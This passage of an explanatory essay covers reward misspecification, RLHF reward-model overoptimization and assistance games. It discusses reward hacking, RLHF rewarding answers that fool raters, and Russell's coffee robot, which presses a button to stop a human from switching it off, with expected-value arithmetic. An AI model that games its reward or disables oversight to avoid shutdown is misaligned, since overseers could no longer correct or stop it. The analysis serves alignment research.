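Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when an incomplete reward does more harm than good. In their model, a person wants more of several features of the world, but limited resources prevent them from all increasing at once. She gives a robot a proxy that counts only some of these features, and the robot changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible.

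For example, a town has 100 units of money for roads, schools, clinics and parks, and the value of each is the square root of what the town spends on it. The best budget is 25 for each, worth 4 × 5 = 20. Suppose the town starts there and hands the budget to a program whose proxy omits parks. The proxy starts at 15. The program moves money out of parks and divides it equally among the other three:

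| Spending on parks | Proxy (roads, schools, clinics) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15.00 | 20.00 |
| 16 | 15.87 | 19.87 |
| 9 | 16.52 | 19.52 |
| 4 | 16.97 | 18.97 |
| 1 | 17.23 | 18.23 |
| 0 | 17.32 | 17.32 |

The first nine units taken from parks raise the proxy by 0.87 and leave the town 0.13 worse off. The last unit raises the proxy by 0.09 and leaves the town another 0.91 worse off, so most of the harm comes when the proxy can barely rise any further.

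Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first proved that, if the robot settles on a final state, every feature omitted from its proxy reward ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could give up a little more of an omitted feature to gain more of one that the reward includes.

This need not be a disaster. The town loses 2.7 at most when it starts from the best budget, because spending on parks can't fall below zero. It may even gain. If it had started with everything in parks, the true value would have risen from 10 to 17.3. The main theorem therefore needs stronger conditions:

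- For any level of value u, the possible states worth at least u form a compact set, which here means that they don't stretch off without limit in any direction. If you push the world far enough any way you like, the result is either impossible or worth less than u.
- At least one omitted feature can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, the robot ends with a true value no higher than u, for any u and any optimization method. The first condition is also necessary. When it fails, there is a proxy that the robot can maximize while the true value keeps returning to at least u.

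To see what the second condition does, suppose the omitted item is drinking water, and the value of each item is the natural logarithm of the spending on it. The even budget is now worth 12.9. The value falls to 10.5 if the program can cut water to 1 unit, to 5.9 if it can cut water to 0.01, and to −3.3 if it can cut water to 0.000001. The loss grows without limit as the floor on water spending approaches zero.

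Widening the proxy helps in the town with square roots, where counting one, two or three of the four items leads to a value of 10, 14.1 or 17.3. It doesn't help in the town with logarithms and no floor, where omitting even one item drives the value to minus infinity.

### Revising the proxy in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied remedies. If a robot can leave the omitted features exactly as they are, raising the proxy does no harm, provided the proxy values the other features correctly. But the robot would have to protect features that nobody has listed.

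Alternatively, the person can keep revising the proxy. Suppose the town starts with 10 units each for roads, schools and clinics and 70 for parks, which gives a value of 17.85. An additional unit of money does much more good outside parks, so a proxy that omits parks is useful for a while. When all four budgets reach 25, the town's value is 20. Stopping the program there leaves the town with a gain of 2.15, but if nobody stops it, the value falls to 17.32, which is below where it started.

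They proved more generally that small improvements in the proxy are true improvements if the proxy counts the features that matter most at the margin, the robot does not waste resources, and it changes the world slowly enough for the person to keep up. If the robot can waste resources, the best guarantee available is to switch it off immediately. If both remedies are used, with omitted features held fixed and the proxy regularly revised, the process converges on the best possible state. They add that the robot must not be able to prevent the person from revising its proxy, and cite the off-switch game for this.

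### Tiredness and shared resources

The teacher and the town's program both neglect what nobody measures, but for different reasons:

| | Teacher | Town's program |
|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Her energy | The town's money |
| Why the unmeasured thing suffers | She has less energy left for it | The program can turn it into something that counts |
| How far it can fall | To the point where she does none of it | To its lowest possible level, including the loss of what was already there |
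| Can a stronger incentive add to the total? | Yes, she may work longer | No, the budget is fixed |
| Does halving the reward help? | Yes | No |
| What helps | Weaker pay, separate jobs, restrictions | Stopping in time, protecting what the proxy omits, revising the proxy |

The school could safely pay the teacher for test scores if the two kinds of teaching didn't compete for her energy, in which case k would be 0. The program could raise the proxy without touching the parks if the town had unlimited money. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call their model a principal-agent problem, but their robot can't withhold effort and earns no wage. Their theorem is about resources, and it neither assumes nor implies the economists' result on pay.

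### Measuring overoptimization

In machine learning, the usual name for this kind of failure is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in RLHF at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train much smaller proxy reward models. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

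They tried two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. For both, they measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and called its square root d. The gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

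Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. In the first formula, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. With invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1, it reaches 2.5 at d = 5 and returns to 0 at d = 10. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Proxy models that were larger or trained on more data led to better gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies learned little. A larger language model gained less from optimization against the proxy but did not overoptimize more.

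Gao and colleagues explain the curves partly by noise. If a proxy score is the true score plus random error of equal variance, an answer that the proxy scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point above average, so half the apparent gain is false. Noise of this kind slows the improvement but can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

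This can happen without tiredness or a shared budget. Gao and colleagues do compare it to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which a proxy also omits something relevant.

Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its starting point, so the training objective is the proxy reward, multiplied by some strength, minus the KL divergence from that starting point. This has the same form as the salesperson's problem, where she weighs a share of output against the cost of effort. Raising the penalty therefore weakens the model's incentive, just as a smaller share of output would weaken hers. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early, because the model followed the same curve but ended sooner, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

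Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of collecting fresh human judgments and retraining the reward model along the way. If the constants stay the same, doing this over k rounds adds β·d·log k to the final score, so four rounds add about 1.4·β·d. Such retraining is the planned revision in Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's table and resembles Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy, but Gao and colleagues took it from existing practice in RLHF.

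Their setup defines the gold model as correct, so it leaves out the errors people make when they prefer an answer that only appears to do what they want.

### Later measurements and remedies

Some newer methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that these methods also overoptimize, and that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them. They used GPT-4's judgments of the answers in place of a gold model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

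Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the highest true reward a proxy can deliver grows roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

If the quality of each possible answer is a random draw from a normal distribution, the best of n draws is on average at most about √(2·log n) standard deviations above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so even an ideal learner can't expect to do better than the best of 2M draws. Aouad and colleagues also proved that some sets of comparisons get within a constant factor of this limit, even if the labels are noisy.

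They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak reward, against 80.3 percent for √M and 57.1 percent for M itself. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0 percent, and in the tests √(log M) was clearly better than log M only for the larger proxies. When they added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fit fell to around 95 percent but the pattern remained.

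If reward were exactly proportional to √(log M), collecting 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, would raise it by only about 40 percent. The rule also implies that developers should increase the KL divergence they allow in proportion to log M, roughly doubling it over the same range. Allowing less wastes data, while allowing more risks overoptimization.

These results come from selecting and reweighting sampled answers, with a model in place of people. Aouad and colleagues say researchers still need to test the rule with human judgments and by training a language model.

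They also describe other remedies, such as lowering the score of answers that the proxy is unsure about or combining several reward models in an ensemble. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking." In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, one of CIRL's inventors, proposed a new definition of reward hacking for proxies that correlate with the true reward, and an improved way to mitigate it. In 2026 Henrik Marklund and colleagues showed in a theoretical model that an agent that optimizes for consequences over a large enough set of outcomes very probably leads to catastrophe.

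### Where the experimenters got the idea

The reference lists show which parts of this work drew on the economics of agency:

| Work | Cites Holmström and Milgrom | Cites Kerr | Cites work on incomplete contracts | Cites work on Goodhart's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues (2022) | No | No | No | Yes |
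| Aouad and colleagues (2026) | No | No | No | Yes |

Economics shaped Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work most visibly in how they frame the problem. They present the gap between a reward and its purpose as a principal-agent problem, cite Kerr on surprising incentives, and trace the idea of an incomplete reward to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield. Their work is linked to the experiments through Gao and colleagues, who cite it when they interpret their curves and again among related work, but nothing in the design of the experiments depends on it. The link does not extend to Aouad and colleagues, who cite Gao and colleagues but not Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell.

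The experimenters therefore reached the economists' general point, that pushing harder on an imperfect measure can make things worse, mainly through Goodhart's law. Economics contributed to this law, though not through principal-agent theory. Charles Goodhart was an economist, and the 1975 paper behind the law was about British monetary policy. Gao and colleagues trace the law's modern wording to a 1996 essay on accountability by Keith Hoskin, and related ideas to a 1969 article by the social scientist Donald Campbell.

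Unlike Goodhart's law, that theory implies that the right strength for a reward depends on how valuable another task is and how much it competes with the rewarded one (p₂ and k in the formula b = p₁ − k·p₂), even if the rewarded task is measured perfectly. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues varied the size of the reward model and the amount of data, but they judged each answer by a single score, so their experiments could not test this.

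## Assistance games and the training of large models

In both RLHF and an assistance game, the system learns the reward function from people rather than having the designer write it by hand. Companies that train large language models chose RLHF. They pretrain a model on text, fine-tune it to imitate replies that people wrote, and then apply RLHF or a variant. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, call this sequence "the dominant paradigm" for general assistants and argue for training them through assistance games instead.

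### One ambiguous request

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a script that removes duplicate customers from a list, but doesn't say which record to keep when two entries for the same customer differ. Of the people who send such a request, 60 percent want the newest record and 40 percent the oldest. The right script is worth 10 to the user and the wrong one 0. Having to answer a question lowers that value by 1, because it takes time and annoys her.

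In an assistance game, the assistant has the same payoff as she does and takes into account that it doesn't know which record she wants. Writing the newest-record script at once gives an expected payoff of 0.6 × 10 = 6. Asking first and then writing the right script gives 10 − 1 = 9, so the assistant asks. It would ask as long as the question lowered her payoff by less than 4.

Under RLHF, the developer shows raters the request with two replies, the newest-record script and the question, and asks which is better. Suppose each rater puts herself in the user's place and picks the reply that leaves her better off. The 60 percent who would want the newest record prefer the script, which is worth 10 to them, to the question, which is worth 9. The other 40 percent prefer the question, which is worth 9 to them, to the script, which is worth 0. The script wins six comparisons in ten, the reward model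 learns to score it higher, and reinforcement learning teaches the assistant to guess. Each comparison records which reply a rater preferred but not by how much, so a small gain for the majority outweighs a large loss for the minority.

Laidlaw and colleagues make the related complaint that RLHF aims at highly rated single replies and so discourages clarifying questions. Developers can counteract this by telling raters to favor questions when a request is ambiguous. The model then asks where the guidelines' writers thought it should, without working out for itself whether a question is worth asking. A model can also infer a good deal from the conversation. If the user mentioned current addresses earlier, she probably wants the newest record. But RLHF doesn't require the model to keep any estimate of what this user wants.

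| | RLHF | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| When people give feedback | Mostly before release, on finished replies | Throughout the task, since everything the person does is evidence |
| What the system is uncertain about | Nothing explicitly; one reward model usually stands in for everybody | What this person wants (θ) |
| Whether it can ask | Yes, as far as raters rewarded questions | Yes, whenever the answer is worth more than the cost of asking |
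| How the designer models the human | A judge outside the task, who picks the better reply with some noise | A second player, who may act in order to teach |
| What earns reward | A high score from the reward model | The person's actual payoff |

The timing of feedback matters because people don't know in advance what a system will have trouble learning. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* points out that designers often collect rewards and demonstrations before training begins, when the human is least sure what information would help. By contrast, when people explain a task to each other, they keep communicating while the learner tries it.

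Laidlaw and colleagues base another argument on the last row of the table. If a script looks right but misses some duplicates, a rater may approve it, and RLHF then rewards the mistake. An assistant in an assistance game gains nothing from fooling the user, because its reward depends on whether the duplicates are gone. This holds only if someone can compute that reward during training. The designer can do this in a simulation, where they choose θ first, but nobody knows θ for real users, so the designer has to rely on some kind of feedback.

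### Learning first or acting first

Rohin Shah and colleagues compared assistance games with reward learning in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). As Ananthakrishnan and colleagues summarize the result, an assistant that plays the game can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward-learning algorithms can.

The script shows one way this can happen. Suppose that in nine lists out of ten the duplicates are exact copies, so it doesn't matter which record the script keeps. A system that settles the user's preferences before acting asks every time and earns 9. An assistant that opens the file first asks only when the copies differ, and earns 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9. Always guessing earns 9.6, so here asking at the start is worse than never asking. The gain comes from letting the assistant choose when to learn, which requires one policy for both learning and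 acting.

According to Laidlaw and colleagues, Shah's group also showed that finding the best assistant for a fixed model of the human means solving an ordinary POMDP. This is the same hidden-goal approach that Fern and colleagues took. It gives up the two-sided planning of CIRL, but a single learning algorithm can be applied to the resulting problem.

### Two objections from 2018

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), by a group mostly at DeepMind, set out the research program that RLHF for language models later resembled. The group considered CIRL as an alternative and raised two objections to it.

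CIRL requires the designer to specify a prior over reward functions instead of a single reward function. The assistant in the script example started with a 60 percent probability that the user wanted the newest record and 40 percent that they wanted the oldest. If the user wants the record with the fewest blank fields, the prior gives that preference no probability, so it is wrong in the same way that a hand-written reward would be.

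Still, a prior is easier to repair than a reward function, because observations can correct it, while a wrong reward function never improves by itself. Suppose the designer gives the true preference a probability of one in a million, and each thing the user does is ten times as likely under that preference as under the alternatives. After six observations the odds are about even, and after eight the assistant is 99 percent sure. But if the prior leaves out the true preference, no number of observations will help, a point that also came up in Russell and Yudkowsky's dispute over fully updated deference. Leike and colleagues' objection is strongest against a prior over everything a person values, and weaker against a prior over scripts.

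The other objection is that nobody can tell the user exactly how to play. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had conceded this, but Leike and colleagues took it further. In an efficient solution, the user might transmit θ in some code, after which both players would maximize a known reward. But if she could do that, she could have given the reward function to an ordinary reinforcement-learning system. Leike and colleagues wrote that in practice users are not very aware of all their preferences, and may find it easier to reveal them through choices.

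RLHF depends on a related assumption, that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce it. A rater who couldn't write the script can still run it and look at the list. In CIRL, by contrast, the human has to act informatively within the task. Leike and colleagues also wanted aligned systems to cost no more and perform no worse than others, so that nobody would have an incentive to build unaligned ones. A method that requires users to follow a computed strategy does not meet that standard.

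They did credit CIRL with two insights that motivated their own work. One was that an agent can optimize a reward it cannot observe directly, which helps when users can't give feedback on every action. The other was that a central difficulty of alignment is finding efficient ways to communicate what the user intends. They also described CIRL as a formal model of reward modeling. So the researchers who argued for what became the standard approach kept two ideas from the assistance-game literature, but not its algorithm.

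### From six recipes to 10^400 houses

In 2016 researchers could solve only very small assistance games. With ten recipes and four actions, the coordinator method had to search through about a million possible rules for how the human chooses an action in each round.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this obstacle. Suppose the robot is considering the plan "prepare meat now, then copy whatever she makes." Because the human knows everything the robot knows and also knows θ, she can work out where each of her actions would lead under this plan and pick the best. The program does the same calculation for her. It checks four actions for each of ten recipes, which is 40 checks in place of a million rules. Malik and colleagues proved that the resulting policy is still optimal. Their timings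 with two ingredients show the difference:

| Possible recipes | Standard method | Malik and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | Out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | Out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Adding ingredients made the problem harder to solve. With three ingredients, the standard method did not finish in two hours, while the new one took five seconds. Combined with approximate search, the new method handled a game with about 10^10 states.

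The solutions included some odd ways of teaching the robot. In one cooking game, a human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and a human who wants a sandwich does nothing for a round. Waiting would waste a round if she were alone, but any ingredient she added might confuse the robot. The robot can infer from the pause that she wants a sandwich, because she would have started with tomatoes if she wanted soup. Pairs that played this way always made the right meal, while pairs that relied on ordinary IRL failed up to half the time.

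Malik and colleagues also let the human make mistakes, provided her choices still depend on how good each action is. When a simulated human taught the robot, the two succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, even if she sometimes erred. When she acted as if alone, they succeeded about 70 percent of the time if she was otherwise rational and about 40 percent if she wasn't. The success rate therefore depends heavily on whether real people teach. A pilot study found some evidence that they do, but Malik and colleagues called it very preliminary.

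### An assistant that builds houses

Games with a handful of recipes teach us little about assistants for open-ended work. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, before 2025 researchers had solved only assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals. Their own game is set in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things from blocks. A person sees the plan of a house and starts building it, while the assistant sees only the person and the blocks. The site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 places, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. The game has over 10^400 possible goals and more than 20,000 possible actions, though most actions are invalid at any moment. Both players gain a point whenever either one correctly places or removes a block, and lose a point whenever either one does so incorrectly.

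The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm also used for RLHF. It learned to build a house when it could see the plan, and learned to do almost nothing when it couldn't. If the assistant is right about a block with probability p, the average reward for placing it is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. An untrained assistant is nearly always wrong, so the clearest lesson it gets is to leave the blocks alone. It then never learns what the person is building. The person's own successes and mistakes also add noise to the shared reward, which makes learning harder.

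Rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself helped a little. But the researchers noted that this is no longer an assistance game and might be dangerous, because the assistant could gain by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it could place them itself. An employer who replaces profit sharing with individual piece rates takes a similar risk.

AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess by simulating possible moves before choosing one. AlphaZero can simulate moves because it is given the rules of the game. The Minecraft assistant isn't given the person's next action or the correct blocks, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a neural network to predict both. For each place in the grid, the network gives a probability for each type of block. If it gives stone 80 percent at one place, the search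 values placing stone there at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Training is possible because the simulator sets the target house, so the predictions can be checked against it.

One simulated builder needed 200 actions when working alone. An assistant trained with the best version of PPO reduced this to 191 and built 7 percent of the house. An assistant trained with AssistanceZero reduced it to 158 and built 27 percent.

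It was hard to make the simulated builder behave like a person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and tested several ways of imitating them. Real people had completed 80 percent of a house after ten minutes. A simulated builder trained only to maximize reward had completed 99 percent, and one trained only to copy people's actions had completed 41 percent, because its small errors accumulated. A builder that combined copying and planning came closest to the real people, at 75 percent, and the researchers used it to train their final assistant.

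They compared this assistant with two others modeled on current practice. One predicted the person's next action and took it when confident, like an autocomplete tool for programmers. The other went on to learn from a human expert helper, much as language models learn from replies that people wrote. All three worked with the same simulated builder:

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
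|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | None |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house with each kind of help, in random order, after a practice round. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitation assistant's helpfulness 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants liked that it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and they removed one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

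This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can produce useful assistants in a complicated setting, but it does not show that they outperform RLHF. The researchers left RLHF out of the comparison because raters would find it hard to judge single actions, such as whether a step to the left was better than a step up. They argue that fine-tuning alone often comes close to RLHF in language models. Their imitation assistant also had little data to learn from, since the expert helped in only half of the 18 sessions, while AssistanceZero could practice in simulation for as long as the researchers liked.

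### Guarantees, and what they assume

Two papers from 2026 approach the computational problem through theory. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a class of games in which one action by the human can reveal what she wants. In its running example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes, with two blocks already in place. The next block has to go at the side for shape A, but it can go at the side or on top for shape B, because the finished shape has a block in both places.

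Suppose the robot gives shape A a probability of 0.3, and the person, who wants it, puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes she is ignoring it expects her to do this every time if she wants A and half the time if she wants B. The probability of A rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35), or about 0.46, still below one half. So the robot completes shape B, and she could not have prevented it. A robot that expects her to teach it infers that if she wanted B, she would have put her block on top to avoid confusion. It concludes that she wants A.

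The paper proves that, in this class of games, the two players reach an optimal pair of policies after responding to each other once, so the calculation is quick. The class includes only games in which each goal can have its own identifying action. The Minecraft game is far outside it, because even if all 20,000 actions were available and perfectly informative, a person would need more than 90 of them to pick out one goal among 10^400. In a chat, one message can convey much more. A user can settle which record to keep by writing "keep the newest record". The case in which she hasn't thought about it remains difficult.

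Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' algorithms, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, come with guarantees for repeated games of any structure. Even a small game, with ten possible preferences and four actions for each player, has 4¹⁰ × 4⁴, or about 268 million, possible pairs of policies. The algorithms avoid searching through all these pairs, and their running time grows only polynomially with the number of preferences and actions. This is an advance for small games, but it does not help with 10^400 houses, because even listing that many preferences is impossible.

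The guarantee also covers a pair of algorithms, one for each player. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the assistant use many standard learning algorithms, but the human has to follow a particular procedure that works out what an ideal coordinator would have chosen. The second objection that Leike and colleagues raised eight years earlier applies to this requirement too.

### What developers use

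Laidlaw and colleagues sketched how to train a language model through an assistance game. The actions would be the user's and assistant's messages, and the hidden θ would be a task description drawn from a large collection. A second language model, prompted with the description, would play the user, and a third would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, θ could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the simulated user, so that the assistant would have a reason to fix bugs the user hadn't noticed. They presented this as future work, and no leading developer appears to have trained a commercial model this way.

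Parts of the sketch exist separately. In 2024 Michael Zhang, Bradley Knox and Eunsol Choi trained models to ask clarifying questions by simulating how a conversation would continue after each possible reply and preferring replies that led to good answers later. In the script example, the question would then receive its 9. In 2025 Shirley Wu and colleagues also trained models with a simulated user, rewarding each reply for its contribution to the whole conversation. Both methods correct the short horizon of RLHF, and neither requires computing how the human should teach.

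Simulated users are more common in testing. In τ-bench, which Sierra released in 2024, a language model plays a customer of a shop or an airline, with instructions that the tested assistant can't see, such as which flight to change and how much to pay. The assistant has to learn these by talking to the customer, and the test checks whether the shop's or airline's records end up correct. This has most of the parts of an assistance game with a fixed human: a hidden goal, a conversation that reveals it, and a score that depends on the goal and not on the customer's approval. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported τ-bench scores. The similarity doesn't show that the design came from assistance games, because anyone who wanted to test a customer-service assistant might arrive at it.

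The word "principal" has spread further. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, uses "principals" for the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. The document compares Claude to an employee but acknowledges limits to the comparison, for instance that Claude isn't paid and can't quit as a person can. It keeps the economic roles of principal and agent but drops the wage and the participation constraint, as CIRL did.

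But the constitution gives a different reason for deference than CIRL does. It asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight, because training may have given Claude mistaken values without anyone, including Claude, noticing. A robot in the off-switch game defers because the human knows more about what she wants, and it stops deferring once it is sure enough of what she wants. Anthropic's argument is much closer to Carey's worry about faults that the robot cannot see, and its remedy resembles Nayebi's ranking of obedience above the task.

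Anthropic could replace "principal" with "boss" throughout its guiding document without changing its training methods. OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users under a "chain of command," a term from the army rather than economics. The vocabulary of agency has therefore reached the documents that guide large models, but the method of assistance games has not visibly reached their training. Some practices, such as simulating users with hidden goals, have the structure of an assistance game but no documented origin in that research.

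Research on assistance games continues on a small scale. Shallow Review, an overview of AI safety research, lists *Assistance games, assistive agents* as a current agenda, with Russell and Dragan among its leading researchers.

### Why so little use

Computation is the explanation researchers in the field mention most, and for the first years it was plainly correct, because a method that ran out of memory at four recipes could not train a chatbot. In 2021 Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games were "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and that the inference methods then available were not good enough to track uncertainty about goals in a really advanced system. He didn't think building current systems as solutions to assistance games would by itself do much to reduce the risk of catastrophe, though he expected it to have other benefits.

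But RLHF doesn't compute an optimal policy either. Developers only need a training procedure that makes the model better, and AssistanceZero does this in a game that Laidlaw and colleagues designed to be affordable for university laboratories. It is unknown whether AssistanceZero's search would work over sentences instead of blocks. Since 2025, then, the computational difficulty of assistance games has been a reason to think that switching to them from RLHF would take effort, but no longer a reason to think it impossible.

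The missing prior and the missing model of the human probably mattered at least as much. In the Minecraft game, the prior came from a collection of houses and the model from 18 recorded sessions. Nothing comparable existed for general conversation in 2016, because no program could play a believable user. Language models now can, and developers have vast numbers of real conversations to compare them with. The remaining danger is that an assistant will adapt to the simulated user's habits. Suppose that 95 percent of users want the newest record, and that guessing is worth 9.5 and asking is worth 9. If the simulated user never minds a question, asking seems to be worth 10, so the assistant learns to ask. Real users then lose half a point on average, because the 95 percent lose 1 each and the other 5 percent gain 9.

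Some researchers have responded by removing θ. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) train an assistant to increase the influence of a person's actions on the environment, so it needs no model of what she wants. They tested it in simulations that included a cooperative cooking game. Dragan, a member of the original group, is a coauthor, and her search for a way around the reward function suggests that it really is hard to model.

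Another explanation is bad timing. Assistance games appeared in 2016, when many alignment researchers expected advanced AI to be a planner that would need a reward function. Christiano and colleagues published their method of learning from comparisons in 2017, and by 2022 it was the standard final stage of training a language model. The first assistance-game assistant that could handle a large space of goals came in 2025, when companies already had raters, software and experience with RLHF. Timing partly explains why companies stayed with RLHF, but it doesn't explain the original choice. Leike and colleagues considered CIRL in 2018, before any company had invested much in either method, and preferred reward modeling on its merits.

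RLHF was also good enough for commercial products, because its weaknesses matter little when requests are short. A user who gets the wrong script can write "no, the oldest" and have the right one in seconds. If needing a second attempt lowers her payoff by 1, guessing yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6, more than the 9 from asking. If the assistant works alone for an hour and a wrong guess lowers her payoff by 6, guessing yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, and asking is better. This implies that companies will take more interest in clarifying questions and hidden goals as their models take on longer tasks. A test like τ-bench, built for assistants that carry out transactions, fits that prediction, but direct evidence is scarce because companies seldom publish their reasons for not using a method.

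The last explanation is that assistance games describe a planner, while developers train networks. Many networks would do well on the same training tasks, but only some of them would take into account their uncertainty about what the user wants.

AssistanceZero illustrates this, even though part of it explicitly predicts the person's goal. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly, the pair completed 80.2 percent of the house, against 79.8 percent with the search. Without the search, the assistant runs faster and helps about as well, but its actions no longer follow from an explicit calculation with the predicted goals. The off-switch theorem concerns a robot that does make such a calculation, so it gives no assurance about how this network would behave with an off switch, or with buildings unlike the ones it trained on.

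That is a strong reason for safety researchers to work on something else, since they valued assistance games mainly for the reasoning behind deference. It explains much less about companies, because a model that asks good questions is useful to them however it works internally.

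## The case against fixed objectives in public debate and policy

AI companies did not adopt assistance games, but Stuart Russell took the reasoning behind them to a much wider audience. He has argued three things:

- A machine with a fixed objective is dangerous if the objective is wrong.
- A machine that is uncertain of its objective will defer to people.
- AI researchers should therefore stop building machines with fixed objectives and build uncertain ones.

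Each claim needs its own evidence. Carey, for example, accepts that a wrong objective is dangerous but doubts that uncertainty removes the danger.

### King Midas, the coffee robot and three principles

In a 2014 comment that the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford quoted, Russell compared a powerful machine with a badly chosen goal to the genie in the lamp and to King Midas's wish: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too.

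Russell calls the method behind such failures the standard model of AI. People give a machine an objective and leave it to find the best way of achieving it. In his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he said that control theory, statistics, operations research and economics all work the same way. He thus presents economics as one of the fields that made the mistake rather than as the source of his remedy.

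His other main example is the coffee robot. He described it most exactly in a 2019 Facebook exchange with Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, and several other scientists. A copy is available as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off, and it has a button that switches off the human. Russell said the robot will necessarily press the button, no matter how unlikely the human is to interfere, and that it needs no hatred or built-in survival instinct to do so.

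Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, there is a 1 percent chance that the human will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables her. Leaving her alone is worth 0.99 and pressing the button is worth 1, so the robot presses it. The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that attacking people is risky because other people retaliate. If pressing the button brings a 3 percent chance that somebody else stops the robot, it is worth only 0.97, and the robot leaves her alone. LeCun added that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.

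Both objections are weaker if the robot's job is ongoing. Suppose it has to fetch a coffee every day for a year, and each day there is a 1 percent chance that she will switch it off for good. It can expect to deliver about 96 coffees if it leaves her alone, and about 354 if it presses the button on the first morning, even with the 3 percent risk. The AI researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, complained that nobody in the exchange saw that they should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy.

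Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes three principles for a machine without this incentive. You On AI's *Stuart Russell*, an online guide, summarizes them:

1. The machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

This is CIRL in ordinary language, and the machine has the same reason as the robot in the off-switch game not to disable its off switch.

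Russell's principles specify where a machine should look for people's preferences, without specifying what those preferences are. Some readers thought he wanted to install one set of values in every machine, but he said in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* that nobody he knows in the field believes in a single universal set.

### From an online debate to the Senate

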